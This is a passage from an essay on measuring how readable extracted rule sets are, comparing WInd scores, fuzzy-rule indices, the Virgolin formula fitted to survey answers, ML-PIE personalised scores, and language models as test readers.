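A ranking of extractors shouldn't depend on whether someone has tidied the output first. Removing the first rule arguably justifies a slightly better score, since it saves the reader a comparison. But anyone can remove it in a few seconds, and doing so has nothing to do with how well CART imitates the black box.

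A cosmetic change has an even larger effect. The worst of the eight rule sets, from another version of GridEx, has 14 rules and a WInd score of 0.13. Joining its seven benign rules with "or", and doing the same with its seven malignant rules, leaves two rules. The reader still has to check the same intervals, but the score rises to 0.88. Forbidding "or" within rules would prevent this, but the score would then depend on a decision about notation.

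When CART and GridEx both have two rules, they get the same readability term, 0.96. But CART's list needs one feature and one threshold, while GridEx's rules test two features against four intervals. A clerk would very likely find CART's list easier to apply, and none of the four scores would reflect that.

The scores therefore fail the second requirement, that cosmetic rewriting shouldn't improve a rule's score. The papers also provide no evidence that the scores match readers' effort, the third requirement, because their experiments compare the scores only with each other and with the researchers' expectations.

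### Letting users weight each notation

Sabbatini and Calegari suggested letting users set a weight for each notation. This would be easy to add to WInd, which accepts any measure of readability loss that grows with the reader's effort. For example, a plain rule might count as 1 and a rule with a formula output as w, a number the user chooses.

For the stock-exchange rules, CART would then count as 6 and CReEPy as w + 1, because CReEPy's second rule is a plain default. With 1 − R² as the predictive loss and equal weights for the three parts of WInd, the two rule sets tie when w is about 6. CReEPy would score better for a trader who finds its formula as hard as five plain rules, and CART would score better for one who finds it as hard as seven.

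This puts all notations on one scale and, unlike a simple count, allows the notation to affect the result. But one weight per notation is crude because it ignores differences between rules in the same notation. A sum of two features with whole-number coefficients would get the same weight as CReEPy's sum of five indices, and a 1-of-9 rule, which is a plain "or", the same weight as a 4-of-9 rule.

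Weights also make a new kind of cosmetic rewriting possible. "Income above 30,000 and debt below 10,000" means the same as the M-of-N rule "at least 2 of these 2: income above 30,000; debt below 10,000". If a user gave M-of-N rules a lower weight than plain ones, a tuning program could improve its score by rewriting every conjunction as an M-of-N rule. A higher weight would remove this advantage, but would penalise an extractor that happened to write its conjunctions in that form.

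The main difficulty is setting the weights. The bank's managers could choose a weight for their own project, but another bank might choose a different one and rank the same rules differently. The ICE paper has a similar problem with the weights it already uses. Sabbatini and Calegari say that setting them remains subjective and that they want to find a sounder method. Weights based on a user's opinion reflect what that user expects to find difficult. To meet the third demand, the weights would have to be based on measured times and mistakes.

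### Indices for fuzzy rules

Researchers who work on fuzzy rules have developed measures for problems that a simple count can't detect. *Interpretability of Linguistic Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems* (Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera, 2011) classifies these measures by whether they concern complexity or meaning, and by whether they apply to the rules or to the labels the rules use.

| | Rules | Labels |
|---|---|---|
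| Complexity | Number of rules; number of conditions | Number of labels; number of features |
| Meaning | Whether rules contradict each other; how many fire at once | Whether labels cover all values; whether they are easy to tell apart |

The measures of meaning check whether a reader can make sense of labels such as the bank's "high" income. Every income is "high" or "not high" to some degree, and the two degrees always add up to 1, a property Gacto and colleagues call complementarity. If an extractor added the label "fairly high", rising from 26,000 to 36,000, a reader would struggle to tell it from "high", which rises from 25,000 to 35,000. The label count would increase by only one, but a measure of distinguishability would detect the overlap.

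The number of rules that fire at once also reflects how much work it takes to apply them. With the earlier pair of rules for credit limits, a clerk needs only one rule for an applicant with an income of 40,000, but has to calculate a weighted average for an applicant with 32,000 because both rules fire. If a quarter of applicants have incomes between 25,000 and 35,000, where both rules fire, the average is 1.25 rules per applicant.

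This measure also applies to plain rules. If all eight combinations of the three loan conditions are equally common, the average is 1.5 for the bank's unordered set and 1 for the tree. However, the same average means different kinds of work for plain and fuzzy rules. When several plain rules fire and agree, the clerk can stop at the first one, whereas a fuzzy system needs all of them to calculate the result.

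Most of the other measures of meaning are uninformative for plain rules. A sharp threshold and its negation always cover every value, don't overlap and have degrees that add up to 1. Plain rules would therefore get perfect marks on these measures, even if a reader found the fuzzy version easier to understand. The measures were designed to help choose between sets of fuzzy labels, and they can do that even if they can't be used to compare fuzzy rules with other notations.

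Even within fuzzy systems, researchers had not agreed on a measure, and Gacto and colleagues described the choice as an open problem. They found that the counts in the top row were commonly used, but that no measures of meaning were widely accepted. They considered the total number of conditions more complete than the number of rules, because it reflects both the number of rules and their length.

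*An empirical study on interpretability indexes* tested whether two fuzzy indices agree, one based on the average number of rules fired and the other on logical properties of the rules. An algorithm searched for fuzzy systems that did well on each index, and minimising the first also minimised the second. This suggests that the two indices overlap, but it doesn't show that either matches how readable people find the rules.

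In *Looking for a good fuzzy system interpretability index*, Alonso, Magdalena and González-Rodríguez (2009) ran a web poll to evaluate the most widely used interpretability indices. The answers were very diverse, though on closer comparison they found some groups of users with similar views. They concluded that a single numerical index wouldn't gain wide acceptance, and recommended one that adapts to the problem and to the user's own criteria.

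A follow-up, *Combining users preferences and quality criteria into a new index*, uses the poll to build such an index. It arranges the aspects that affect interpretability in a hierarchy and lets users enter their preferences. Like weights for each notation, these preferences make the score fit one user better but make it harder for two users to agree on a result. The poll also records opinions, and people may disagree about which fuzzy system looks easier to understand even if they would all make the same mistakes when using them.

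### A formula fitted to survey answers

Researchers can calculate weights from how well people answer questions, rather than asking people for the weights directly. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues did this in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) for mathematical formulas of the kind an extractor might output.

They generated 1,000 random formulas and asked multiple-choice questions about them in an online survey. Some questions were about a formula's output. For example, people saw (5x₁ + 1)/cos(x₂ − 3.14), with x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 6.28, and had to choose the closest of four values, which was −41. Others were about how a formula behaves as one variable changes, such as whether it stays within limits. People also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4.

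The survey received 334 responses with eight answers each, or 2,672 answers in total. The researchers grouped formulas with the same values on four features: overall size, number of operations, number of non-arithmetic operations such as sines, and how far non-arithmetic operations are nested inside one another. They dropped groups with fewer than 10 answers, which left 73. For each group, they multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They then fitted this equation, which gives the result as a percentage:

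estimated interpretability = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nesting

Size is the total number of variables, constants and operations. An extra addition therefore lowers the score by 0.7 points, plus 0.2 for the new number or variable, while an extra sine lowers it by at least 4.1. Unlike the count-based scores, this score gives different parts of a notation different weights, which come from people's answers.

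To test the equation, the researchers repeatedly fitted it without one of the 73 groups and predicted the result for that group. The predictions explained about 55% of the variation, with a mean absolute error of 26%. This is a moderate fit for group averages, and predictions for individual readers would probably be worse.

The next table applies the equation to outputs from the earlier examples. These calculations aren't in the paper.

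| Output | Size | Operations | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0 | 78.9 |
| 0.3 × income − 0.5 × debt | 7 | 3 | 76.2 |
| CReEPy's weighted sum of five indices | 19 | 9 | 70.8 |

CReEPy's formula scores only eight points lower than a constant, which seems far too little to anyone who has tried to work the formula out by hand. One reason is that the survey didn't include formulas like this one. Its formulas had at most four variables, and the only constants were whole numbers from 0 to 10 or multiples of 3.14. The equation counts 0.63 as one constant, just like 1, so it can't account for the extra arithmetic. The researchers also excluded formulas with a constant output, so the score in the first row is an extrapolation too.

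Multiplying correctness by confidence can also hide differences in correctness. A formula that 60% of people answer correctly with full confidence gets the same score as one that 90% answer correctly with two-thirds confidence, although the second is easier to use correctly. The score also leaves out time, which was the main difference between layouts in the experiment by Yuan and colleagues.

The sample may not represent people like the bank's clerks either. Virgolin and colleagues emailed the survey to students and staff at their own research institutes and shared it on Twitter and in a Reddit forum about mathematics. They didn't fit separate equations for different levels of expertise because they had too few respondents and an uneven spread of experience.

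The equation doesn't meet the first demand, because it has no terms for "and", "at least M of" or fuzzy labels, so it can't compare a formula with a set of plain rules. It only partly meets the second. "0.3 × income" scores 78.0 and "income × 3 ÷ 10" scores 77.1, though they take nearly the same work to calculate. That 0.9-point difference is small, but a tuning program would still exploit it. The equation meets the third demand better than the four combined scores do because it was fitted to people's answers, although it also mixes in their confidence.

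Virgolin and colleagues then used the equation to guide an algorithm that searches for accurate formulas, and compared it with the usual method of keeping formulas short. Across 13 data sets, their formulas were at least as accurate at the same position on the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They describe their formulas as arguably more interpretable, but this is their judgement and was not tested on new readers.

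### A separate score for each reader

*Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2021) trains a small neural network to predict which formulas a particular user will find interpretable, instead of using one equation for everyone.

While an algorithm searches for accurate formulas, the user sees two at a time and clicks on the more interpretable one. The network learns from each click, and its estimates immediately guide the search. To keep the number of questions low, the system asks about the formulas whose estimates are least certain. It measures this by making 10 predictions for the same formula with parts of the network randomly switched off, then checking how much they vary. Before the first click, the network trains on estimates from the 2020 equation.

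In experiments with 61 participants and two data sets, the networks learned very different estimates for different people. Participants also tended to prefer the formulas found with their own network to those found with standard measures. This supports the view from the fuzzy-systems poll that people disagree about what is readable. But the participants only clicked on the formulas they preferred and didn't have to apply them. Two people who prefer different formulas might still take equally long to use each of them.

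The method could extend to other notations more easily than the equation could. It needs only models that can be shown on a screen, and Virgolin and colleagues mention decision trees as an example. A trader could compare CART's six rules with CReEPy's two and click on one. But the network would need new inputs, because its current ones, such as the number of constants and the number of different variables, describe only formulas.

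Even then, the scores would be hard to combine with fidelity. The training data only show which of two formulas the user chose, so the network learns an order and not how much harder one formula is than another. An order is enough for an algorithm that treats accuracy and interpretability as separate goals, but WInd multiplies the two and so needs meaningful differences. The scores of two users can't be compared either, since each network has its own scale.

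A personal score like this could put all notations on one scale for one person. Whether cosmetic rewriting improves the score depends on that person's choices and the network's inputs. A canonical measure must also be one that all parties can apply, and a personal score is not designed to be.

### Language models as readers

A language model could replace human readers. A program could give it a set of rules and some new cases, then count the wrong outputs. This follows the definition of comprehensibility used by Fürnkranz and colleagues, except that a machine applies the rules. The same test would work for the 2-of-3 line, its DNF and the points system, so it could score different notations on one scale.

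Asking a language model which of two rule sets is more readable would be a different test. The model's answer would be comparable to a click in ML-PIE or a vote in a poll, and could depend on what it has learned people usually say about short rules or decision trees.

Neither test guarantees that cosmetic rewriting leaves a rule's score unchanged. Checking this would require giving the model two versions of the same rule, such as the two forms of the nurse-or-teacher condition, and comparing the scores.

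We would need separate evidence that the scores match readers' effort, because different things can be difficult for people and machines. A clerk may lose her place in a tree with 2,047 leaves, while a program doesn't get tired. Most people find it harder to multiply by 0.63 than by 1, but the two are equally easy for a model with a calculator. A useful test would give people and the model the same rules in several notations and check whether the model makes the most mistakes on the rules that take people longest. Agreement on plain rules alone wouldn't be enough, since the score has to measure the extra effort of switching to another notation.
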